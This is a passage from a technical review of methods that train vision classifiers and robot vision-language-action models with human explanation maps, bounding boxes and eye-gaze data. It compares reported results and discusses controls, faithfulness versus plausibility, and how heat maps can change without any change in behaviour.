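- **Contrast:** $\text{MSE}(h, t) + \text{MSE}(1 - t, f)$, which pushes the wrong class's map away from the right class's map, wherever that is.

In the example, $t - f$ is 0, 0 and 1, so the difference loss would reveal the reliance on the background.

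The table compares these losses with CYBORG on three tasks, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the network scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the iris task, the network must detect attempts to deceive an iris scanner, for instance with a printed eye or a patterned contact lens. The test uses a kind of attack absent from training.

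| Loss | Chest X-rays | Iris attacks | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYBORG | 0.866 | 0.786 | 0.602 |
| Difference | 0.857 | 0.770 | 0.651 |
| Per-class | 0.856 | 0.752 | 0.651 |
| Contrast | 0.855 | 0.790 | 0.609 |

None of the new losses helped on chest X-rays, the only task where training and test data came from the same source. The gain of 0.004 on iris attacks is much smaller than the variation between runs.

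On synthetic faces, the difference loss raised AUROC by about 0.05 overall. The gain was 0.07 to 0.09 for the four generators in the StyleGAN family, one of which had supplied training faces. AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.03 for the other two, StarGANv2 and ProGAN, even though ProGAN is StyleGAN's predecessor. The task remained hard even with human maps, as CYBORG's AUROC was only 0.602.

Piland and colleagues compare their losses only with CYBORG. They don't include a network trained on labels alone or on random maps, so their results can't show how much of the performance comes from the human maps.

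### Cheaper annotations

Painting or outlining regions is slow, so researchers have looked for annotations that take less time. In 2023, Rao and colleagues studied guiding classifiers with bounding boxes, including when only a small share of the images had them.

Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, asked people for even less. Their method, CRAYON, starts from a trained classifier and computes a Grad-CAM map for each training image. Two people see the map and answer a question such as "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" CRAYON treats the map as relevant if both say yes and irrelevant if both say no, and doesn't use it if they disagree.

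Let $M$ be the original map and $M'$ the map of the network during fine-tuning. CRAYON adds one of two losses to the classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}} = \sum_{h,w} M'_{hw}(1 - M_{hw}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{irrel}} = \sum_{h,w} M'_{hw} M_{hw}$$

The first keeps the highlight on regions people approved, and the second moves it away from regions they rejected. If a rejected map has the value 1 on the lake, 0.1 on the bird and 0 on the sky, the network is penalized for highlighting the lake, but it is penalized less for highlighting the sky than for highlighting the bird. It therefore learns from the rejection which region to avoid, but not where the bird is.

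Lee and colleagues collected answers from 5,893 people for three datasets. In Waterbirds, about 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background, water or land, but only half of the test birds do. In Biased CelebA, the task is to recognise smiles. Nearly all the black-haired people in the training data smile, and nearly all the blond ones don't. For these two datasets, the table gives accuracy on the combination with the lowest accuracy, out of four such as waterbirds on land. The Backgrounds column gives ordinary accuracy on pictures with swapped backgrounds. All figures are percentages.

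| Training | Annotation | Waterbirds | Biased CelebA | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | None | 28.4 | 32.6 | 78.3 |
| Further ordinary training | None | 22.5 | 37.8 | 77.9 |
| Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty | Outlines | 54.0 | 42.2 | 80.1 |
| Bounding-box guidance | Boxes | 66.4 | 33.3 | 80.8 |
| CRAYON | Yes/no | 72.3 | 83.3 | 80.9 |

The gains on the first two datasets are very large, probably because one strong shortcut causes most of the original classifier's errors. Judgements on about 500 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images were enough to reach 69.7%.

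Yes/no answers surprisingly outperform outlines, which contain more information. Lee and colleagues think this is because outlines contain only zeros and ones, while a network's map varies smoothly, so forcing the map to match an outline does damage. The comparison on Biased CelebA is also somewhat unfair to the older methods. The dataset has no outlines, so Lee and colleagues used fixed shapes over the eyes and mouth, and boxes around these include cheeks and often hair. On the Backgrounds data, CRAYON and boxes perform almost equally well.

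The "yes" answers matter more than the "no" answers. On Waterbirds, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}}$ alone reached 67.4% and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{irrel}}$ alone 46.6%, possibly because a "no" doesn't show which region is right. Fine-tuning a different network, ConvNeXt, on the judgements about the first classifier's maps also raised its worst-group accuracy from 66.2% to 76.7%.

Further ordinary training is a useful control because it shows that the gain doesn't come from extra training steps. Random yes/no answers would have been a better control, but Lee and colleagues don't report trying them.

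### Masks from a second network

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, dispense with human annotation. In their method, ALIGN, a second network produces a mask $M$ for each image $x$. If $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label, the main loss for the mask is:

$$\Big( f_y(x \odot M) - f_y\big(x \odot (1-M)\big) - 1 \Big)^2$$

A second network learns to produce a mask for each image. Its main loss term is small when the classifier is confident given only the part of the image inside the mask and unsure given only the rest. Other terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier then learns to make its Grad-CAM map match the mask, and the two networks take turns training.

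The formula makes the mask depend on what the classifier already uses. If the classifier relies on the lake to identify waterbirds, the best mask may well mark the lake. A person's map would not have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on the classifier.

Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs that share five categories. ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training by an average of 0.7 points on new photographs from the collection used for training. On the other three collections, it was more accurate by an average of 1.3 points, but the results ranged from a gain of 6.6 points to a loss of 7.6.

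They also replaced the learned masks with two kinds made without regard to the task. One came from a general segmentation program, and the other was the brightness of each pixel. Hong and colleagues conclude that both improve on training without a mask, but their VLCS results don't support this, since accuracy rose in only one of the eight comparisons. In that comparison, brightness masks reached 86.90% and ALIGN's own masks 86.91%. In the other three collections, ALIGN's masks beat brightness masks by 0.1 to 2.4 points. Like random maps, the brightness masks help test whether a mask's content matters, and the results suggest that it usually does, but not always.

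### The same masks without an explanation loss

Any method that uses object outlines gives the network information that ordinary training lacks. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters that the network gets this information through an explanation.

Their own method divides an image into 50 regions and searches for the few that best support the network's answer. It scores a set of regions $S$ by showing the network only $S$, and then everything except $S$:

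$$F(S) = p(y \mid S) + 1 - p(y \mid \text{all regions except } S)$$

The loss penalises the score of the most important region if that region lies outside the object's outline. It also penalises any increase in the score from later regions outside the outline, but it does not penalise regions inside it. The penalties apply only every tenth training step, and only to images that the network already classifies correctly and confidently. Like the sufficiency and uncertainty objectives in VisFIS, they act on the network's output when parts of the image are missing.

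The controls used the same outlines to edit the training images. One removed the background at random, and the other, Mixed-Rand, replaced it with the background of another image. Neither used a loss on explanations. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs, for three pretrained networks on two datasets.

| Training | Saliency-Bench: CLIP | ViT | ResNet-101 | ImageNet-S: CLIP | ViT | ResNet-101 |
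|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.6 | 53.8 | 41.2 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 70.3 |
| Background removal | 64.4 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 80.1 | 76.9 | 70.8 |
| Mixed-Rand | 64.8 | 58.8 | 55.9 | 80.6 | 74.9 | 69.1 |
| *Where Not to Learn* | 65.4 | 58.1 | 55.9 | 79.8 | 79.4 | 73.1 |

On Saliency-Bench, the new method gained 7.6 points on average, and so did Mixed-Rand. The outlines helped there, but training on explanations added no benefit beyond that of changing the backgrounds. On ImageNet-S, the new method gained 1.3 points on average while both controls lost a little, so the explanation loss seems to have an advantage on that dataset. Chen and colleagues don't report a run with random outlines.

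Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned an AI agent that taps buttons on Android screens, using a box around the correct button as the human annotation. The share of correct taps rose from 84.6% to 89.2%. These percentages match 55 and 58 correct taps out of 65, and each method had only one training run, so the result is only a first indication. They also call it preliminary.

### Chest X-rays

In medicine, a model that relies on shortcuts can be dangerous, and expert annotations are expensive. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) used chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. They trained a separate DenseNet-121 to recognise each of seven conditions, with roughly 1,000 to 3,000 positive images per condition.

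Their extra loss takes the brighter half of the network's Grad-CAM map and measures how much of it lies outside the boxes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = 1 - \frac{\sum \hat{H}^+ \odot M}{\sum \hat{H}^+}$$

Here $\hat{H}^+$ is 1 in the brighter half of the map and 0 elsewhere, and $M$ is 1 inside the boxes. The loss doesn't require the network to highlight a whole box, because radiologists' boxes often include a lot of healthy tissue.

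Training with the maps did not make diagnosis more accurate. Median accuracy stayed about the same at every strength of supervision, and mean accuracy fell slightly as supervision increased. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the best accuracy during training was about one point lower than with ordinary training.

With stronger supervision, a larger share of the whole heat map fell inside the boxes, but a smaller share of its brightest half did. That is odd, because the loss is supposed to increase the second share. One possible reason is that a map of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so the training code may have used a smoother version that behaves differently.

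Faruqui and Dubey describe the more concentrated maps as more faithful, but they compared the maps only with radiologists' boxes, which measures plausibility, not faithfulness. They compared their method with ordinary training but not with training on random boxes.

All the images came from one dataset, so a shortcut that works in training probably works in the test too, and avoiding it would do little to improve the test results. Testing the same networks on X-rays from another hospital would show whether the radiologists' boxes help when such a shortcut fails.

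## 2021–2026: whether more human-like explanations reflect changed behaviour

Networks trained on human maps usually produce heat maps that look more like human maps. Their answers may now depend on the regions people marked, but the heat maps can also change while the answers depend on the same things as before.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, deliberately produced the second outcome. They fine-tuned three image classifiers with the ordinary classification loss plus a term that acts on the heat map. HINT's loss has the same general form, but their extra term moved the heat maps to wrong or uninformative places. The heat maps changed radically, even on new images, while accuracy fell by only about two points.

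They then checked whether one of these networks had stopped using the objects. When they disturbed the pixels that the original heat maps ranked highest, confidence fell almost equally fast in the original and altered networks, so both seem to have relied on much the same regions. The altered network's heat maps were a worse guide to those regions than a random order. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) reports similar manipulations and concludes that explanation methods should not serve as proof that a model decides fairly.

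Someone who trains on human maps isn't trying to deceive anyone, but training can lower the explanation loss by the same route. A small example shows how. Suppose a coloured square in the corner of a picture has strength $x$, which is 1 when the square is present and 0 when it is absent, and that it adds this amount to the score of an answer:

$$g(x) = 2\min(1,\, 2x)$$

At $x = 1$ the function is flat, so its gradient is zero and the square is blank in a gradient heat map. Yet removing the square lowers the score by 2. A loss that penalises the gradient at $x = 1$ would not correct this dependence on the square. Workers like those in HINT's trust study, who saw only the heat maps, couldn't have noticed it.

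### Heat maps and accuracy on X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, began with the common assumption that a network which generalises well has heat maps in the right places. Their work, published at a conference in 2021, led them to doubt it. They trained a ResNet-18 in five ways that use masks of the relevant region:

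- **Masked:** train on images in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled.
- **ActDiff:** keep the network's internal representation of an image close to its representation of the shuffled version.
- **Adversarial:** train a second network to tell the two representations apart, and train the classifier to prevent this.
- **GradMask:** penalise the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores outside the mask.
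- **Ross and colleagues' penalty:** apply their 2017 gradient penalty outside the mask.

The first experiment used artificial pictures, and the task was to tell whether each contained one cross or two. A small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the right answer in training and the wrong answer in the test. The ordinary network learned to rely on the box and had an AUROC of 0 in the test, meaning it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross pictures the wrong way round. On these pictures, heat maps that overlapped more with the crosses did go with better test results.

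The results were different on real X-rays. One task was to recognise an enlarged heart in images from two hospital collections. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection, and in the test 90% came from the other. A circular mask excluded the edges of the image, where the collections visibly differed. The other task was to recognise pneumonia, with radiologists' boxes as masks. Here the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam through the patient (front to back or back to front), and its relation to the disease was again reversed in the test.

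The table shows averages over ten runs. Overlap is the area shared by the heat map and the mask, divided by the total area they cover. The heat maps are made by hiding parts of the image and recording how the output changes. None of the five methods trains these heat maps directly.

| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
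| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff improved AUROC the most, but its overlap halved. GradMask raised the overlap of gradient heat maps from 0.10 to 0.17, but the overlap in the table stayed the same and the network still performed at chance. On hearts, the masked network had the best AUROC and slightly less overlap than the ordinary network. When Viviano and colleagues removed the link between hospital and disease, GradMask again improved the heart heat maps, but AUROC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94.

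The results are weaker evidence about some of the individual methods. The search for good settings gave Ross and colleagues' penalty the lowest weight allowed on both tasks, so the last row is close to a test of no penalty. ActDiff's gain on pneumonia may also have little to do with masks. In a second search, Viviano and colleagues allowed much smaller weights, and ActDiff reached 0.71 with a weight of about $10^{-12}$. A term multiplied by so small a number can hardly affect training, although they suspect that the penalty is very strong on this dataset. The learning rate, which was several hundred times lower than the ordinary network's, is a more likely cause of the gain.

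These doubts about why accuracy improved don't support the assumption that a network can be judged from its heat maps, because accuracy and the heat maps did not improve together, whatever the cause. Viviano and colleagues add that their tests used small datasets with large shifts, so the relationship may be stronger elsewhere. They also suggest that the mismatch arises because a mask marks only a region of the image, and the cause of poor generalisation may not be confined to one region. Two hospitals' images can differ in the lungs as well as at the edges, and a network can learn a feature inside the mask that also responds to something outside it.

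### A test with known shortcuts

Dembinsky and colleagues built a dataset in which they controlled the shortcut. Each image shows an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, such as a shirt or a shoe, at a random size, angle and position on a small photograph. The task is to name the item, out of ten classes. The exact outline of the clothing serves as the human annotation. The images contain one of three shortcuts, or none:

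- **Patch:** a coloured square in the upper left corner, like the markers on some medical images.
- **Background:** a photograph whose subject goes with the clothing class, so that shirts might usually appear on pictures of ships.
- **Colour:** a tint over the whole image, like the differences between two scanners.

The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained Vision Transformer (ViT), using 20,000 images for each version of the dataset.

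They tried the four VisFIS objectives separately and all together. Sufficiency edits the training images to show only the clothing, and uncertainty edits them to show only its surroundings. Invariance and alignment are losses on the explanation, here a gradient map.

Earlier studies had mostly measured one or two effects of such training. Dembinsky and colleagues measured four:

- **Robustness** is accuracy on new images in which the shortcut is random, so that it matches the class only 10% of the time.
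- **Reliance** is accuracy with only the clothing visible minus accuracy with only the shortcut visible. A network that scores 60% from the clothing and 90% from the shortcut has a reliance score of −30 points.
- **Plausibility** is the share of the heat map's total importance that lies on the clothing.
- **Faithfulness** is a score from a test that removes parts of the image in the order the heat map ranks them.

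### Accuracy and reliance

The ordinary networks did learn the shortcuts. As a shortcut became more reliable in training, accuracy rose on test images that kept it and fell on those that didn't.

Editing the images corrected this best, raising accuracy under random shortcuts by up to 4.8 points on average, almost entirely through sufficiency. The losses on explanations raised it by at most 1.6 points on average. All the methods helped mainly where the shortcut was strong, and none made a notable difference on images without one. The reliance scores were consistent with this. With sufficiency, the ResNet18 scored higher from the clothing alone, and a patch or a strongly linked background became less dominant. Uncertainty sometimes reduced accuracy from the shortcut alone, but often reduced accuracy from the clothing too.

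Accuracy often fell at the same time on images that kept the shortcut. This doesn't count against the method, because relying on the shortcut raises accuracy on those images.

Sufficiency worked much less well against colour. If most shirts in the training data have a red tint, keeping only the shirt also keeps the tint, so the network can still learn that red means shirt. The same edit completely removes a patch or a background. Losses on the explanation have a similar problem, because a heat map that covers the shirt looks right whether the network uses its shape or its tint. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) found something comparable in computer-generated scenes of simple objects, where the main difficulty was a misleading grey colour. Correcting the heat maps moved them towards the relevant objects, but the network's rule still seemed to differ from the right one.

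### Plausibility

The methods ranked in roughly the reverse order for plausibility. Invariance and alignment increased the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 points on average. Sufficiency had a smaller effect, although it changed the networks' behaviour most. The overlap between the shapes of the heat map and the clothing improved less than the share of importance did, so training seems to have moved importance onto the clothing without making the heat maps trace its outline.

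Dembinsky and colleagues computed the heat maps in six ways. Improvements were similar for the plain gradient, which the losses had trained directly, and for two methods built from it, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad averages gradients over 64 slightly noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the change in each pixel.

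Improvements were weaker and less consistent for the other three methods. Occlusion, which Viviano and colleagues also used, covers one small square at a time. LIME and SHAP hide many combinations of larger segments and fit a simple formula that predicts the score based on which segments are visible. All three measure the effect of removing part of the image, while a gradient measures the effect of changing it slightly. In the example of the coloured square, training can reduce the gradient to zero even though occlusion still shows an effect of 2.

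That example can't explain everything, because Integrated Gradients would reveal the square. Its path from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ crosses the steep part of the function. Since the Integrated Gradients heat maps improved along with the plain gradients, the losses probably did more than flatten the score around each training image. Heo, Joo and Moon likewise found it harder to alter heat maps that combine gradients from many points. In one attempt with SmoothGrad, the network lost around 10% of its top-five accuracy.

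### Faithfulness

To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues remove parts of an image in $n$ steps, once from the most to the least important and once in the opposite order. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the network still gives its original answer after $i$ steps in the first order, and 0 otherwise. $L_i$ is the same for the second order. The Decaying Degradation Score is:

$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

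The weight $w_i$ starts at 1 and shrinks quickly, so the early steps count most. A high score means the answer changes soon when the supposedly important parts are removed first and stays the same when they are removed last.

Suppose an image has four parts: the coloured square, the shirt and two pieces of background, and the network's answer depends only on the square. A heat map that ranks the square first, the shirt second and the background last scores $1 + 0.42 + 0.13 = 1.55$. If training swaps the square and the shirt in the heat map without changing the network's behaviour, the score drops to 0.42, because the new heat map is less faithful even though it is more plausible. A network that depends only on the shirt would also score 1.55 with a heat map that ranks the shirt first. A high score therefore shows that the heat map describes the network, even if the network relies entirely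 on a shortcut.

In the experiments, faithfulness did not track accuracy or plausibility. Invariance and alignment improved it in some cases, mainly for gradient heat maps of the ResNet18, while sufficiency often lowered it. With the background shortcut at 95%, sufficiency made the ResNet18 more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but DDS fell for all six kinds of heat map. Faithfulness improved more often for the ViT, perhaps because it started lower, but no objective was consistently best.

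With the patch at 95%, the combined objective improved the ResNet18's accuracy, its reliance on the clothing and the plausibility of its heat maps, but DDS fell. Dembinsky and colleagues think the heat maps moved further towards the clothing than the network's behaviour did, and so no longer showed the network's remaining sensitivity to the patch.

DDS could also fall because the network switched to evidence that is harder to erase, even if the heat map describes that evidence well. The patch is small, so the first few steps can remove it entirely. A shirt covers more of the image, and a network may still recognise it when some of its pixels are missing. Dembinsky and colleagues don't separate the two possible causes, though they do question whether tests based on removing pixels capture the right notion of faithfulness for networks trained in this way.

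They relate their findings to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise it. Agreement with human annotations may be a reasonable sign of good behaviour in an ordinary network, but it is much weaker evidence in a network trained to produce that agreement.

### How far the result carries

The shortcuts are artificial and the outlines are exact. Real annotations are rougher, and real shortcuts may be partly hidden behind the object or mixed with useful context.

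The accuracy gains are also somewhat too high. For each objective, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five weights and reported the one with the best accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts, which produces a gain even when the objective does nothing. If chance alone moved each result by about one point (one standard deviation), the best of five would be 1.2 points too high on average. That is about three quarters of a 1.6-point gain, but only a quarter of a 4.8-point gain. All the objectives had the same advantage, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the size of any one gain.

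This choice also affected the other measures, because the researchers took them on the networks with the best accuracy. Choosing weights for plausibility made the plausibility gains more consistent, but invariance and alignment still did better. The combined objective might have done better if the researchers had tuned its four weights together.

### Explanation losses that change behaviour

Invariance and alignment constrain the gradient only at each training image. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, extended Ross and colleagues' penalty to the area around it. If $m$ marks the irrelevant features, their penalty is:

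$$\max_{\|\xi\| < \epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|$$

It searches for the change $\xi$ to the irrelevant features, up to size $\epsilon$, at which the network is most sensitive to them, and penalises the gradient there. If this largest gradient is at most $\delta$, changing the irrelevant features by up to $\epsilon$ can change the output by at most about $\delta\epsilon$, so the penalty on the explanation also limits the network's behaviour. In the coloured-square example, the gradient is 4 wherever $x$ is below 0.5, so a penalty covering the range from 0 to 1 would detect the network's reliance on the square.

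Finding the exact maximum is too slow for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximated it with random sampling, a targeted search, or an upper bound. The table gives each network's percentage accuracy on the group of images where it did worst. The shortcuts are marks added to handwritten digits, coloured patches beside harmless skin lesions, and the background behind plant leaves.

| Training | Digits | Skin lesions | Leaves |
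|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 85.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Random sampling | 88.9 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Targeted search | 89.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Upper bound | 94.7 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

So losses on explanations can change behaviour a great deal, even on real photographs. Some of the differences are uncertain, because results on leaves varied by 20 points or more between runs for both the older penalty and random sampling. Also, unlike a colour tint, these shortcuts can be isolated with a mask.

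In their work on perturbations, Heo and colleagues measured a further weakness of the older penalty. They placed a digit next to a coloured half-image that revealed the label. The penalty reduced the typical gradient on the coloured half to about 0.002, but this was still 26% of the gradient on the digit, because the network had become less sensitive to everything. Training the network to keep its answer when the coloured half changed reduced that share to 5%. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 72.5% for the penalty alone.

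Results also depend on the explanation method. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) used Grad-CAM by default. Replacing it with SmoothGrad raised accuracy on an unfamiliar photo collection from 46.6% to 50.2%, and better guide maps raised it to 56.8%. Dembinsky and colleagues trained only with plain gradients, so their low figure for explanation losses may not hold for stronger versions of those losses.

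### What a claim of better explanations should show

Researchers who report better explanations should compute them with methods they did not use in training. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) show why in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They took a text classifier that judges whether a review is positive and trained the attention weights of its last layer to match the words people had marked. The weights' agreement with people rose from 36 to 79, on a scale where chance is about 50. But agreement stayed at 58 when measured with DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole network, so the match was confined to the last layer.

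When Ferreira and colleagues instead forced a match on attention combined across all layers, agreement according to DecompX rose to 77, indicating that the classifier relied more on the marked words. But its score on reviews from another website fell from 94.4 to 92.4. Forcing a match on only the last layer had raised that score slightly, from 94.4 to 95.1, without increasing reliance on the marked words.

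Claims about changed behaviour also require behavioural tests, such as measuring accuracy before and after training with only the marked region visible and with only the suspected shortcut visible. *Divisive Decisions* pointed out that heat maps for the correct class alone can miss what separates it from the others. Scores from behavioural tests are easier to compare than to interpret on their own. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, measured how a text model's confidence changes when only the marked words remain. On the same datasets, BERT generally lost confidence and the newer ModernBERT generally gained some. A good score did not predict that training on the marked words would help, and Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure mostly captures the effect of the missing words.

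Accuracy should be measured on data in which the shortcut fails, and researchers should either choose their settings without looking at those data or disclose that they used them. Viviano and colleagues repeated their X-ray experiments with validation images that had the same shortcut as the training images. ActDiff's AUROC on pneumonia fell from 0.68 in the main experiment to 0.33, below the ordinary network's 0.37. The weight of its penalty had changed only from 1.6 to 1, so the earlier result probably depended on using images in which the shortcut failed to decide when to stop training. Viviano and colleagues recommend taking validation images from a different source than the training images, which doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is.

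The random-map control, which trains a network on random masks, is also relevant here. Neither Viviano and colleagues nor Dembinsky and colleagues used it, though the latter propose training on deliberately implausible masks. If heat maps came to match random masks as readily as human ones while the network's behaviour stayed the same, this would show directly how much explanations can change without a change in behaviour.

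The explanation method also needs testing on networks whose behaviour is already known. *GridVQA-X* (2026) provides two such networks for visual question answering, one trained to use the relevant objects and their positions, and one trained to bypass them using a planted shortcut. If a method produces similar heat maps for both, it can't show whether training on human maps has changed what a network uses.

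## 2023–2026: eye-gaze supervision for vision-language models and robots

The workers who made VQA-HAT used a mouse to sharpen parts of a blurred photograph, whereas many newer datasets record where people look while they do the task. HINT compared human maps with gradients of an answer's score. Most of the newer methods instead use the maps to train attention weights, as Liu and colleagues did in 2016, or to teach a model to write image coordinates into its reasoning.

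*ChartGaze* (Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for preferring eye tracking to mouse tracking. The cursor moves more slowly than the eye, so mouse maps lag behind attention. Eye-tracking maps from different people also agree more closely. In a 2017 comparison by Tavakoli and colleagues, mouse data from 90 people could not match eye-tracking data from 15.

### Gaze as an input and as a training target

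A model can use gaze to work out what its user means. Someone wearing an augmented-reality headset might ask "What is it?" while looking at one object among many. In *Voila-A* (2024, first released in 2023), Yan, Ji and colleagues built a vision-language model that takes a heat map of the user's gaze as an extra input and adds it to the quantities that determine the attention weights. Gaze data were too scarce for training, so they used mouse traces from people describing pictures aloud, thinned out until the average trace map resembled the average gaze map. On 100 questions with real gaze, GPT-4 as judge preferred Voila-A's answers to those of two older models. Voila-A still receives the user's gaze when it answers, so this result doesn't show that gaze teaches a model anything lasting.

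Salamatian and colleagues used gaze only in training. They recorded 4,638 gaze maps from 32 students answering yes/no questions about charts. They then added a loss equal to the squared difference between a gaze map and the model's attention weights, averaged over its early layers. An error at the most-viewed spot counts 11 times as much as one at a spot nobody looked at. Compared with fine-tuning on the same questions without this loss, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 2.6 points on three models. On a fourth, which had already trained on more than 120,000 charts, it rose by an insignificant 0.2 points. The comparison can't show whether the gains came from where people looked or from a side effect of adding a loss.

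### GazeAct

Much of the recent work on gaze concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup and place it on the plate" and output robot movements. The instruction stays the same throughout the task, but the relevant part of the scene changes from the cup to the plate, and gaze shifts with it.

For *GazeAct*, 20 people steered a robot by remote control while an eye tracker recorded their gaze on its camera feed 300 times a second. Each person gave 15 demonstrations of each of 40 tasks, 12,000 in total. Operators saw one of three cameras at a time, but the model receives all three images, so a program transferred each gaze point to the other views using depth measurements and matching image details. In a check of 300 frames, the transferred points were off by 1.4 image patches on average. When the program found no reliable match,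 it used a blob in the centre of the image as the training target instead of human gaze. In a sample of five tasks, this happened for 21% of targets in the left wrist camera and 29% in the right.

The model divides each image into patches. Let $G_j$ be the share of gaze on patch $j$, blurred and averaged over a short time, and $S_j$ the share of attention that the model gives that patch in light of the instruction. The training loss is:

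$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda \sum_j G_j \log \frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

The first term rewards copying the operator's movements. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between gaze and attention. If gaze is 0.6 on the cup, 0.3 on the plate and 0.1 on the table, while attention is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.60. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The KL divergence differs from the cross-entropy of Liu and colleagues only by an amount that depends on the gaze alone, so both losses have the same gradient.

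After training, the robot needs no gaze data. The researchers ran 100 trials of each method on each of 18 real tasks. Half the trials used the familiar set-up, and in the other half the researchers moved objects, changed their appearance or added distractors.

| Trials | Without gaze (%) | With gaze (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar set-up | 55.8 | 66.8 |
| Changed scene | 40.3 | 50.3 |
| All | 48.1 | 58.6 |

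Success rose on all 18 tasks, by between 3 points (hammering a nail) and 25 points (placing a cup on a plate). Many of the individual gains could be due to chance over 100 trials, but chance is unlikely to explain gains on every task. The published confidence intervals account for variation between trials but not between training runs, so they somewhat understate the uncertainty in the average.

Gaze improved success by about as much in the changed scenes as in the unchanged ones. Shortcuts fail in the changed scenes, so we would expect a larger gain there if gaze helped mainly by stopping the robot from relying on them. The robot may simply have learned the tasks better. The method also raised the success rate of another robot model, OpenVLA, from 45.2% to 55.7% on six tasks.

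### Is there a random-map control?

*GazeAct* also tested other attention targets on six of the tasks. Its forerunner, *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026), ran a similar test in simulation. Pani and Yang used the same loss but had no recorded gaze, so they used a network to predict it. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attention target | *GazeAct*, six real tasks | Pani and Yang, ten simulated tasks |
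|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5 | 85.9 |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5 | – |
| Gaze predicted from short video clips | 67.2 | 95.5 |
| Gaze predicted by DeepGaze | – | 86.3 |
| Blob in the centre | 55.5 | – |
| Equal weight on every patch | 49.5 | 57.1 |

Equal weights are a poor control because they push the model to spread its attention everywhere, which could hurt performance even if gaze had nothing useful to add. The central blob is a better control because it is concentrated like real gaze but is the same for every image. It lowered success by four points. Together, these runs make it unlikely that just any loss on attention would have produced the gain.

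*GazeAct* does not include an equivalent of the random-map control that Shrestha and colleagues ran on HINT. The closest equivalent would be shuffled gaze, meaning real gaze from a different moment or demonstration. This would keep the typical shape and movement of human gaze and remove only its connection to the scene. DeepGaze is similar in one respect, because it predicts where people look in still pictures, so its maps are human-like but not tied to the action. Those maps gave almost no gain.

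In *GazeAct*, predicted gaze produced more than half of the gain that recorded gaze did. The predictor was trained on recordings of people, so this result doesn't show that human data are unnecessary. Neither study tested plain outlines of the cup and the plate, which would show whether a model needs gaze data or only needs the important objects marked.

The weight of the gaze loss matters as much as its source. In *GazeAct*, the success rate was 73.5% with $\lambda = 0.001$, 58.0% with 0.01 and 38.0% with 10. Pani and Yang had found the same pattern on four sets of simulated tasks, with averages of 90.8%, 82.2% and 41.6%, compared with 82.0% without gaze. A weight only ten times too large therefore erases the benefit. The agreement between the two studies makes it less likely that the best weight was a lucky choice.

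### A gaze mark drawn on the image

Gaze can also be drawn on the camera image instead of being used to train attention. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Gaze Prompts*, on six real tasks for a two-armed robot. They recorded the operators' gaze with a virtual-reality headset and trained three versions of the same model, π0. The first used no gaze data, the second used Pani and Yang's attention loss with real gaze, and the third used head-camera images with a small cross drawn at the gaze point in every image. When the third version runs without an operator, a small network predicts where a person would look and a program draws the cross there. The table gives success rates in per cent, from 50 trials per cell.

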